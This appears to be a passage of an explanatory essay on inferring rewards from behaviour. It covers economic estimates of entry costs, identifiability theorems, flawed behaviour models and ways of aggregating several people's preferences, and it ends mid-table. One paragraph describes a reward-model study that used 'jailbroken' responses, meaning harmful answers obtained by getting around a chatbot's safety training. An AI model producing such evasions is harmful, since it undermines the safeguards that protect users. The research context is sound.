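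The economist knows the operating profits, how demand changes and exactly how often the firm enters and leaves in each state. That still isn't enough to separate the entry cost, the fixed cost and the scrap value. Data on such costs are extremely rare, so economists usually set one of them to zero:

| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
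| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost per period | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |

All three columns fit the firm's behaviour perfectly. In the second, somebody pays the firm to enter. In the third, entry costs more than twelve times the true figure, and the firm gets back more than that when it leaves.

The columns are related by potential shaping. Pick any number x and set

scrap value = 10 + x

entry cost = 9 + 0.95x

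fixed cost = 5.5 − 0.05x

The second column has x = −10 and the third has x = 110. If x is positive, the firm pays 0.95x more to enter, saves 0.05x in every period it stays, and gets x more when it leaves. After discounting, these changes cancel however long the firm stays. For example, a firm that enters and leaves one period later makes 0.5 in all three cases: −9 + 0.95 × 10 under the true reward, 0.5 + 0.95 × 0 in the second column, and −113.5 + 0.95 × 120 in the third.

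Suppose a government now wants to encourage entry. It can pay each entrant a fixed 0.9, or it can pay 10% of the entry cost. In truth the two policies are identical, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. The predictions are not:

| | Before | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed subsidy of 0.9** | | | | |
| Chance of entering in low demand | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
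| Gain in the firm's value | | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| **Subsidy of 10%** | | | | |
| Chance of entering in low demand | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Chance of staying in medium demand | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain in the firm's value | | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

The gains are for a firm outside the market when demand is low.

With the fixed subsidy, entering and leaving a period later yields 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 in every column. The percentage subsidy is a share of the entry cost, which depends on x. Under the true values, the cycle still yields 1.4. With the scrap value set to zero, 10% off an entry cost of −0.5 takes 0.05 from the firm, so the subsidy acts as a small tax and the cycle yields 0.45. With the fixed cost set to zero, the subsidy is worth 11.35 and the cycle yields 11.85. The predicted firm therefore enters at almost every opportunity and, if demand is medium, leaves almost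 at once to collect the next subsidy.

Some of the tie-breaking rules from earlier sections do little better. One picks the three costs with the smallest sum of squares, which are also the most probable costs under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. This gives x of about −9.6 and an entry cost of about −0.1, and the percentage subsidy is again a slight tax. Minimising the sum of absolute values doesn't give a single answer, because every entry cost from −0.5 to 0 ties.

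Changing the dynamics was harmless in one case. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues made all three levels of demand equally likely in every period, the chance of entering in low demand was 87.0% in every column. This is because x doesn't vary with demand, so its effects cancel however demand moves. The condition therefore allows new dynamics if they involve only the part of the reward that the observer already knows. This assumes that the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value don't vary with demand in some way the model leaves out.

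They also gave the firm the entry cost of a second, more profitable market, which lowered its true entry cost from 9 to 6. Economists make this kind of comparison between regions and between groups of workers. The inferred cost fell by only 1.1 when the scrap value was set to zero in both markets, and by 50.5 when the fixed cost was set to zero instead. The firm's true chance of entering when demand was low rose to 91.4%, while the predicted chance was 81.7% with the scrap value set to zero and almost exactly 100% with the fixed cost set to zero.

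### Land prices as evidence about values

Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied real decisions about American farmland, where researchers don't set the true rewards as they do in a simulation. They used satellite-based land records from up to 515 counties between 2008 and 2013. Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops, and the cost of planting depends on how long the field has gone without crops. Earlier work by Scott had chosen among the equally good explanations by setting the unobserved costs and benefits of not planting to zero.

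The new study replaced this assumption with the sale prices of fields. If many similar buyers compete, the price of a field should equal the value of owning it. These state values are all that behaviour leaves undetermined, so measuring them removes the ambiguity. The method makes its own assumptions about the land market, but an economist can investigate them.

The land prices led the researchers to reject the usual restriction. "No crops" includes pasture and hay, which have costs too. The average estimates also changed:

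| Cost per acre of planting | Usual restriction | With land prices |
|---|---|---|
| After a year of crops | $722 | $1,229 |
| After one year without crops | $2,584 | $1,119 |
| After two or more years without crops | $5,071 | $4,530 |

Farmers sometimes leave land fallow for a year to let the soil recover, which should make the next planting cheaper. Only the estimates that use land prices show this saving, which is about $110. Under the usual restriction, a fallow year appears to make planting $1,862 more expensive.

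Both sets of estimates give the same answer to one policy question. If crop returns rise permanently by 10%, cropland grows by about 5.7% in the long run (an elasticity of 0.57). The estimates agree because the change affects only a part of the reward that the data identify.

The second question concerned a tax on fertiliser. Because a fallow year saves fertiliser, the researchers represented the tax by raising the cost of replanting in proportion to that saving. In the model estimated with land prices, the tax reduces cropland, as expected. Under the usual restriction, the estimated saving is negative, so the tax works as a subsidy and cropland rises by about twice as much as it falls in the model with land prices. The rejection of the usual restriction is better supported than the size of either response, because the estimated planting costs have wide margins of error and the researchers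 report none for the responses.

### Bounds in place of one answer

An analyst who lacks land prices or similar data can report every answer that the evidence allows. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, search the feasible reward functions for the ones that give the largest and smallest effects. Under mild conditions, every effect in between is also possible. The analyst can then add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range.

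One example is a similar firm and a subsidy of 20% of the entry cost. The mildest set of assumptions is that a firm outside the market earns nothing, that the entry cost and fixed cost are not negative, and that the operating profits are known. A second set requires, among other things, that the entry cost be at least one period's profit but no more than the firm could expect to earn by staying forever. The last assumption is that the scrap value doesn't depend on demand.

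| | Truth | Mildest assumptions | Adding limits on profits and entry costs | Adding a constant scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of being active (percentage points) | −6.4 | −12.4 to 0 | −12.4 to −3.4 | −12.4 to −4.2 |
| Change in the firm's value | 0.95 | 0 to 1.82 | 0.45 to 1.82 | 0.64 to 1.82 |

The subsidy reduces the time the firm spends in the market, because leaving costs less when it is cheap to come back. The mildest assumptions rule out an increase, and the second set rules out zero effect. The second set also rules out a scrap value of zero, so in this example a common normalisation contradicts modest assumptions that its users might well accept.

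Kalouptsidi and colleagues then returned to a 2007 study of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout. It had compared a subsidy on export revenue with subsidies on the fixed cost of exporting and the cost of starting to export. With scrap values set to zero, the revenue subsidy brought in the most exports per peso and the entry subsidy the least. The new paper used the same data on 64 Colombian producers of knitted fabric from 1981 to 1991:

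| Export revenue gained per peso of subsidy | Mildest assumptions | Adding limits on profits and entry costs | Adding a constant scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue subsidy of 2% | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed-cost subsidy of 28% | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
| Entry-cost subsidy of 25% | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate because it changes known revenues by a known percentage. Under the mildest assumptions, the fixed-cost subsidy might beat it. Under the second set of assumptions, the revenue subsidy ranks first, but the order of the other two is undetermined. The original ranking returns only if scrap values are assumed to stay constant as exchange rates and demand change. Without that assumption, firms with low export revenues might have higher scrap values and so enter and leave repeatedly, while the most productive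 firms stay, which would make the entry subsidy look better. The paper's introduction suggests that entry subsidies could then outperform the other kinds, but their estimated range never reaches 15.1.

These ranges describe what would remain unknown even if the estimates were exact, and the small sample adds a separate uncertainty. Under all the assumptions, the 90% confidence interval is 13.5 to 18.0 for the revenue subsidy, 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy and 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry subsidy. These intervals overlap, so the ranking is less certain than the table makes it look. An agent choosing a subsidy could use the ranges to plan for the worst case, but the ranges alone don't determine which one it should choose.

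### From firms to artificial agents

The economic results apply directly to IRL that uses the maximum causal entropy model. With the random shocks that economists usually assume, a forward-looking firm's choice probabilities follow the same equations as that model with a noise level of 1, so an engineer who infers rewards with it faces the same condition. Suppose software ran the simulated firm with the rewards inferred by setting the fixed cost to zero. It would match the old manager's decisions perfectly, so no test on those decisions could reveal the fault. Once the government introduced a percentage subsidy, the software would abandon the market in almost every period of medium demand.

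But none of these studies trained an artificial agent. Skalse and colleagues proved theorems but ran no experiments, and the economists predicted how firms and farmers would respond to a policy. The sizes of the errors depend on two particular normalisations, and a reward model with millions of weights might produce smaller or larger ones. The theorems also assume that people behave exactly as the behaviour model describes. If that model is wrong, it adds further errors to those described here. Fu and colleagues' experiments, which applied inferred rewards under new dynamics, are more direct evidence, though they used small simulated environments.

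The condition is also harder to meet for assistants than for firms. A firm facing a subsidy still chooses between the same two actions, but an assistant usually has actions that the person never had, such as comparing every route in a second or booking a taxi in advance. The person's choices determine the reward for a new action only if that action is the right kind of combination of options they have already faced.

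## Whether more observation can remove the ambiguity

The assistant could learn whether the commuter likes saving time from a single morning's choice between routes E and F, because they are equally quiet and only F saves time. Another year of choices between A and B would not reveal this. Optimists about reward inference have used this difference to prove that a few well-chosen situations can determine a reward function almost completely. Their proofs rely on a correct behaviour model, and pessimists doubt that anyone will have one for real people.

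### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let an experimenter choose the environments in which a person acts. They ignore differences in scale and added constants, which they compare to counting in dollars or cents. Any other ambiguity arises because the experiments so far could not distinguish two reward functions, and the right experiments can remove it. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, so they require a method to succeed only for people who have some preferences.

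If a person is a perfect optimiser whose reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter can create any environment with the same states and actions, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. Suppose the person's favourite place scores 1 and their least favourite scores 0. The experimenter offers a choice between staying in a third place and a gamble that leads to the favourite or the least favourite with even odds. The person's choice shows whether the third place scores above or below 0.5. Repeating the choice with the odds of reaching the favourite set to the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range each time, so ten choices locate the score to within about 0.001.

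Few experimenters can build any environment they like. Amin and Singh show that when experimenters must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each step comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible selection. In a follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh note that most earlier work used a single environment, and that studies with several tried only to mimic the person's behavior in those same environments.

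### Counting unknowns and equations

When behaviour is noisy, even less variety in the observations can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that, in the entropy model, the reward can be determined up to an added constant from behaviour under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

The person who leaves home for the office 90% of the time shows how this works. Their reward function has three numbers: one for the trip, one for staying at home and one for being at the office. Their behaviour supplies only one number, the 90%. An added constant is harmless, so we can set the reward for staying at home to 0. That leaves t, the reward for the trip, and o, the reward at the office. If the noise level is 1 and p is the chance that the person sets out, the equations of the entropy model reduce to

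t + γo = log[p / (1 − p)] − γ log(1 − p)

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, this gives t + 0.9o = 4.27, which has infinitely many solutions. One is (2.2, 2.3), which describes someone who likes the trip and the office about equally. Another is (−6.8, 12.3), which describes someone who hates the trip and loves the office. These are the same two explanations as before, shifted so that staying at home scores 0.

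Suppose we also observe someone with the same rewards who cares less about the future, with γ = 0.5. Their behavior gives a second equation, which leaves only one explanation. If they set out 30% of the time, that equation is t + 0.5o = −0.67. Subtracting it from the first gives 0.4o = 4.94, so o is about 12.3 and t is about −6.8. If they set out 90% of the time, o is 2.3 and t is 2.2.

Larger problems can have more equations than unknowns. In the earlier example with ten states and four actions, one policy left 10 numbers free, and a second policy supplies 30 more equations. The surplus equations act as a check, because often no reward function will fit both policies if the two people have different rewards or the behaviour model is wrong. The home and office example has no surplus, so it always gives an answer, even if the second person goes to the office less often because they dislike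 it.

Counting equations is not enough, because some may repeat others. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test that a computer can run. For each action, the test places the tables I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. It then stacks the results for all the actions into one table. With n states, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when this table has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. If only the discount factor differs, the result depends on whether the actions lead to sufficiently different places. A single person's behaviour determines a state-only reward under the same condition.

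Sometimes observing more people can't remove the ambiguity, however many are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what anyone does. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days doesn't alter any choice, so behaviour can't show whether a commuter enjoys rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when the state includes a variable like this. The ambiguity is harmless when an assistant only helps the commuter choose a bus, but it matters if the assistant can suggest moving to a drier city.

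### How different is different enough

These results assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that with real data, the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data produce only small errors in the answer.

Suppose the second person's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, and they set out 90% of the time. The equations t + 0.9o = 4.27 and t + 0.89o = 4.25 still have a single solution. But if we mistakenly record 91% instead of 90% for the second person, the inferred value of o falls by 21, from 2.3 to about −18.7. With γ = 0.5, the same mistake changes o by only 0.4. To reach the same accuracy with the closer pair of discount factors, an observer would need about 2,500 times as many observations of the second person.

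*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that passing the rank test can mean very little. In its example, a person earns 1 per step in a good place and 0 in a bad one. In the first environment, the next place is bad 75% of the time, whatever the person does. In the second, it is bad 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad place raises this chance by β. The two environments pass the test for any β above zero, however small.

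If β is 0.01, the person takes that action 49.8% of the time, while someone who preferred the bad place would take it 50.2% of the time. An observer would need roughly 200,000 choices to tell the two people apart reliably. With fewer, they might infer the opposite of the true reward. In a new environment, where actions have a real effect on where the person ends up, planning with the opposite reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

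Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure based on angles. In each environment, some changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour, and these changes form a flat space, such as a line or a plane. If the spaces for two environments are almost parallel, a change that has no effect on behaviour in one has almost none in the other. In the office example, the two lines of solutions cross at about 15° with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and at 0.3° with 0.9 and 0.89. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the angles between the spaces for two environments are large enough and the inferred reward fits both people closely, that reward also works well under any other dynamics. With a single environment, they can guarantee this only for small changes in the dynamics.

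### Learning rewards that transfer

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) tries to make better use of limited data when an observer has expert demonstrations in one environment and wants a policy for another. The usual method estimates the reward and then plans with it, so any error left in the estimate carries directly into the planning. The paper's coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the main effect of that error.

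They tested it on a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The experts supplied 2,500 episodes of 20 steps from the original environment. Another 25,000 episodes came from a target environment, where patients responded differently to treatment. At the lowest noise level, the average squared error in the estimated values of target states fell from 83.4 to 6.7, but the regret of the resulting policy barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.168.

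In the coupled method, Hao and colleagues first fix the reward for giving no treatment, then estimate the other rewards relative to it, so the method doesn't choose among equally good reward functions. More data brings the estimate closer to the reward function that this normalisation selects, but that function may still be wrong for new dynamics, as happened when economists set the firm's scrap value to zero.

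In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates the task. It first cycles through a list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that matter for transfer and are still uncertain. After the first phase, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of the list's length.

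In one test, the learner had ten training environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and saw 100 demonstrations. The table shows the loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Training environments differ evenly | Training environments differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
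| Cycling only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the training environments differed evenly from one another, using a variety of them helped much more than actively choosing among them. When some were near-duplicates and others unusual, active choice also helped a lot. With a single environment, inferring a reward transferred worse than copying the expert, even though transfer is the main argument for inferring rewards.

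In a second test, with 100 mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that it valued all reachable cells equally.

Villin and colleagues also prove that, for an environment outside the list, part of the loss may come from features of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and that more demonstrations in the listed environments can't reduce that part. Their experts were simulated, and the learner knew the experts' noise level. The theory allows for experts who don't quite fit the model, but adds an error that grows with the mismatch.

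### Small mistakes in the behaviour model

Any model of how real people choose will always be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy models still guarantee the correct ranking of policies when the only mistake is in the noise level, because that mistake just rescales the inferred reward. Any other mistake removes the guarantee. For a model that assumes perfect optimisation, every mistake removes it.

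An approximately correct ranking might still be useful, so Skalse and Abate also measure the size of the error. They use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1, ignores harmless differences, and is small only if using one reward in place of the other loses little. If the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the error can reach at least 0.5, a distance at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

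In the office example, suppose the person has γ = 0.9 and loves the office so much that o is 1,000. They still set out 90% of the time, so the trip must be worth about −896. An observer who knows the value of o but assumes γ = 0.91 infers −906. An assistant that plans with −906 and the correct discount factor sets out only 0.3% of the time. But if o is 12.3, the same mistake lowers the chance of setting out from 90% to 89.5%. The theorem covers the worst case, which in this example requires huge rewards that almost cancel. Limiting the size of rewards therefore helps here, as it did for the bus.

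Skalse and Abate find a similar weakness when the observed policy is slightly off. If someone chooses an option 50.1% of the time, they slightly prefer it, but an observed rate of 49.9% would imply the opposite preference. They acknowledge that their proof only shows this problem for people who are nearly indifferent about everything, which is unlikely. But in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, the same problem arises for a person with clear preferences, because their actions make little difference.

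### People who change their minds

The models so far use ordinary discounting, with a constant factor γ. Evidence from psychology suggests that people discount hyperbolically instead, for example by giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership gives −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards gives 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

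−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it beats going home, which is worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

Someone who doesn't foresee the change of mind buys the membership and never exercises. Someone who foresees it doesn't buy the membership, and someone who sticks to the original plan buys it and exercises. All three have the same rewards, but an observer who assumes perfect optimisation with ordinary discounting would have to conclude that the first person enjoys buying memberships, or enjoys going home with one.

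Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation and exact knowledge of how the person discounts don't remove the ambiguity. In nearly every environment where tasks have a maximum length, some reward functions predict the same behaviour but have different best policies for a planner with an ordinary discount factor γ. The theorem excludes the case where γ equals the person's discount over the first step, which is 0.5 here. Ordinary discounting is the only kind that never produces such changes of mind, so a designer who wants the assistant to plan consistently needs information that the person's behaviour may not provide.

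### Ambiguity about the model

If an observer's model is wrong, more observation can even make the observer more confident in a false conclusion. Suppose a student has nine days to write a report, and an observer uses the noisy model with a noise level of 1. The observer starts with even odds that writing on a given day is worth 1 more or 1 less than waiting. After the student waits for six days, the odds are about 400 to 1 that they would rather not write. The student then writes the report on the last day. They may have cared about it all along but put off an unpleasant job.

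A model can predict someone's behavior accurately and still be wrong about what they value. If someone revises for 99 days and takes an exam on day 100, a model in which they just love revising correctly predicts 99% of their days. We could expose the mistake by offering them the qualification without the exam, because the model would wrongly predict that they would keep revising. But if a smoker would keep smoking in every environment we could create, their smoking would fit two models equally well, one in which they value smoking and one in which they are addicted and wish they could stop.

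Variety therefore removes ambiguity about the reward once the model is fixed. It can also rule out some wrong models, because when there are more equations than unknowns, there may be no reward that satisfies them all. But it can't rule out a wrong model that makes the right predictions everywhere. Negating both the reward and the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, always produces such a model.

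Removing the ambiguity by observing more environments also requires the reward to stay the same across them. A commuter may love a slow ferry on holiday and hate it on a workday. The designer can include "on holiday" in the state, but then the holiday rewards are separate unknowns, and holiday choices no longer help determine the workday rewards.

### Evidence about how people choose

To choose between behaviour models, an observer needs another kind of evidence, such as behaviour on tasks with known goals. If an experimenter pays people to find the quickest route, their mistakes show how they plan. We then have to assume that they make similar mistakes when pursuing their own goals. Shah and colleagues used simulations to study how planning can be learned from tasks with known goals.

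Records of what people knew also help. If we know which timetable a commuter had read, we don't have to treat a wrong belief as a preference for route B. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic for the inference. Long records of one person are more useful than snapshots of many people because they can show what earlier actions were for, such as the exam a student was revising for.

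For the smoker, the most relevant evidence is what they say about smoking, whether they pay for help to quit, and what they choose after time to reflect. Using this evidence requires judging that considered choices are a better guide to someone's values than their habits. Most of us would accept that for cigarettes, but might hesitate over someone who always intends to work late but always goes home to their children.

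Improving a model of human irrationality can help even if the model remains imperfect. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong one reduced them. They recommend combining behaviour with other data and planning cautiously in case the inferred reward is wrong.

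## Adding up the inferred rewards of several people

Multiplying all of one person's rewards by ten doesn't change which option is best for that person. But if a planner adds up several people's rewards and picks the option with the highest total, that person counts ten times as much. A rule that sets the scale of each person's rewards therefore also sets how much each person counts.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives an example with two equally large groups. In the first, 90% of people gain 1 from a proposal and 10% lose 1, for an average of 0.8. In the second, 30% gain 1 and 70% lose 1, for an average of −0.4. The sum is positive, so the planner adopts the proposal. If everyone in the second group feels three times as strongly, their average is −1.2 and the planner rejects it. Everyone's choices are the same in both cases, so the paper leaves the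 scale to the planner's discretion.

### Three flatmates

Suppose three flatmates must agree on X or Y, and we have watched each of them choose between the two many times. The first picks X 99% of the time. The other two pick Y 80% of the time. Here are three ways to combine their choices:

| Method | First flatmate | Each of the others | Combined result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rewards inferred by the logit model | 4.60 for X | 1.39 for Y | 1.82 for X | X |
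| Give everyone the same range, then add | 1 for X | 1 for Y | 1 for Y | Y |
| Fit one model to everyone's choices | X 99% of the time | X 20% of the time | X 46% of the time | Y |

The first method uses the noisy choice model with a noise level of 1, which assumes that people who choose inconsistently are nearly indifferent. The first flatmate's reward gap is ln 99, or 4.60. The other two each have a gap of ln 4, and together their gaps add up to 2.77. The third method treats all the choices as if one person had made them.

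The logit sum gives more weight to people who choose more consistently. Someone who picks X 99% of the time outweighs three people who pick Y 80% of the time. At 99.99%, they outweigh six. Someone who never picks Y has an infinite inferred reward gap between X and Y, so they outweigh any number of such people. Pooling the choices limits this effect. In a group with two people who pick Y 80% of the time, a third person going from 99% X to 100% raises the overall share of X only from 46.3% to 46.7%.

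If all three flatmates are equally noisy, X is the better choice. But if the first flatmate is just more careful, with a noise level of 0.25, that flatmate's true gap is only 1.15, which is smaller than either of the others', and Y is better.

### Arguments for a common unit

Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can compare one person's gain with another's loss. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration" (quoted in Karni and Weymark, 2024, *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*).

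John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem assumes that each person, and society as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. It also assumes that society prefers one lottery to another whenever nobody is worse off with it and somebody is better off. Under these assumptions, society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double one person's utilities and halve that person's weight, the social ranking stays the same. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that expected utilities are only one way to represent a person's preferences. Squaring a set of positive utilities keeps their order, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the unsquared numbers measure well-being.

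The best defence of something like the logit sum goes back to Francis Edgeworth, who proposed in 1881 that the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure should count equally for everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from the axiom that society should prefer a change affecting only one person exactly when that person does, and should ignore it if they can't tell the difference. Under some technical conditions, each person's weight is then the inverse of their smallest noticeable difference.

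Psychologists usually call a difference noticeable if people detect it 75% of the time. In the logit model, a 75% choice rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10. Measured in steps of that size, the first flatmate prefers X by 4.2 steps and the other two prefer Y by 1.3 steps each. Adding logit rewards therefore amounts to counting noticeable differences.

This gives sensible answers in some cases. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres from the car park, so they should get the nearest space. Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss a case that looks unfair, in which a wine connoisseur gets the better bottle because a layperson can barely taste the difference. They reply that the layperson could learn to taste it, so a planner who thinks ahead may give them good wine now. That reply is less convincing for people who will never make fine distinctions, however much they enjoy the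 wine.

Range normalisation sets everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. If someone is indifferent between tea and a lottery with a 70% chance of their best option and a 30% chance of their worst, tea scores 0.7. Karni and Weymark defend this method with an impartiality axiom. If a change raises one person's score by 0.2, lowers another's by 0.2, and leaves everyone else indifferent, the axiom requires society to be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not, and defend it as a normative judgement.

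The result depends on which options are included. Suppose we add Z, which the first flatmate ranks halfway between X and Y. The other two hate Z so much that X is only a tenth of the way down from Y to Z. X now beats Y by 1 for the first flatmate and loses by only 0.1 for each of the others, so X wins. Adding Z has reversed the decision, even though Z is nobody's favourite. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the same problem, says that every normalisation with Pareto-optimal results has this weakness, and is also vulnerable to lying, unless it lets one person decide everything.

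*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising the variance of each person's utilities, because this most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. Suppose there are ten options. One person likes a single option and is indifferent among the rest, while another likes five equally and the other five not at all. Their utilities have the same range, but the first person cares about the outcome in 9 of the 45 pairs of options and the second in 25. Setting both variances to 1 makes the gap between liked and other options 3.33 for the first person and 2 for the second. The squared gaps, added over all pairs, then come to 100 for each person. The normalisation still depends on which options the planner lists.

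In a newer approach, Caradonna and Raines (2026, *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*) use an operation on outcomes as an external standard for comparing people's utilities. They call the utilities comparable if the operation, such as giving everyone an extra unit of a good, raises every utility by the same amount. For lotteries over money, if the operation moves a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best, the result is the same sum as range normalisation. If the operation expands or shrinks every lottery around the worst prize, the result is the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, which ranks lotteries in the same way as multiplying the utilities (the Nash product).

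These units can lead to different decisions. If the flatmates can use a lottery, adding their utilities, scaled by each person's range, selects Y with certainty. Maximizing the Nash product, with each person's worst option set to 0, gives X a one-third chance. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their utilities measure felt happiness, and they say a planner needs further economic or moral reasons to choose among the valid units.

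Engineers already have to choose how to scale each person's weights before combining them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) infers each stakeholder's feature weights, scales them to a Euclidean length of 1 and averages them. It mentions scaling each person's weights to add up to 1 as an alternative.

For example, suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two features and another cares about both equally. Patient A scores 1 point lower than patient B on the first feature and 2.7 points higher on the second. Under the Euclidean scale, the averaged weights are (0.85, 0.35), and patient A's total is higher by 0.10. If each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are (0.75, 0.25), and patient A's total is lower by about 0.08. The ranking changes because the Euclidean scale gives more total weight to the stakeholder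 who cares about both features.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Developers of language models usually pool their raters' comparisons without inferring a separate reward for each rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways that aren't included in the reward model's input, the standard method ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, as it did in the earlier example with near-copies. This voting rule is called the Borda count.

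Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ranking responses by inferred reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response must equal the observed one, since otherwise changing that response's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings match. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any reward.

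Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if each rater always picks the response they like more, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with the share of responses they like less, then averages these shares across people. Pooling therefore fixes everyone's scale by spacing their options evenly, however large or small the real gaps in utility are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose seeing this information reduces utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but users prefer answers without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues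 also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences may lead a planner to cater to the most extreme people.

Pooling ranks responses by average utility if the differences among raters act like the same random noise on every response. But no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can recover that ranking in every case.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. Suppose three raters rank X above Y above Z, and two rank Y above X above Z. X wins 80% of its comparisons and Y wins 70%. If the two raters who prefer Y falsely rank X last, X falls to 60% and Y comes first with its unchanged 70%.

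Giving people different instructions can have the same effect as asking different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which people judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses, one safe and one "jailbroken", meaning a harmful answer produced by a prompt that got around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the jailbroken response higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both.

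Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that disagreement shows up as a wide spread. In their best version, ranking responses by the low end of this distribution reduced the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Most of the benefit came from using the low end, since the same model had a rate of 32% when they ranked by its ordinary scores.

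### When the model overrules everyone

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges reward learning by two standards from voting theory. If everyone prefers one response to another, Pareto optimality requires the model to rank the preferred response higher. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce that ranking. The Borda count always meets the first standard but can fail the second. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward must be a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry fitting and a wide range of similar methods can fail both.

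Here is a small example, adapted from a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Two commuters care only about quiet and one cares only about saving time. Each compares every pair of four routes:

| Route | Quiet | Time saved | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
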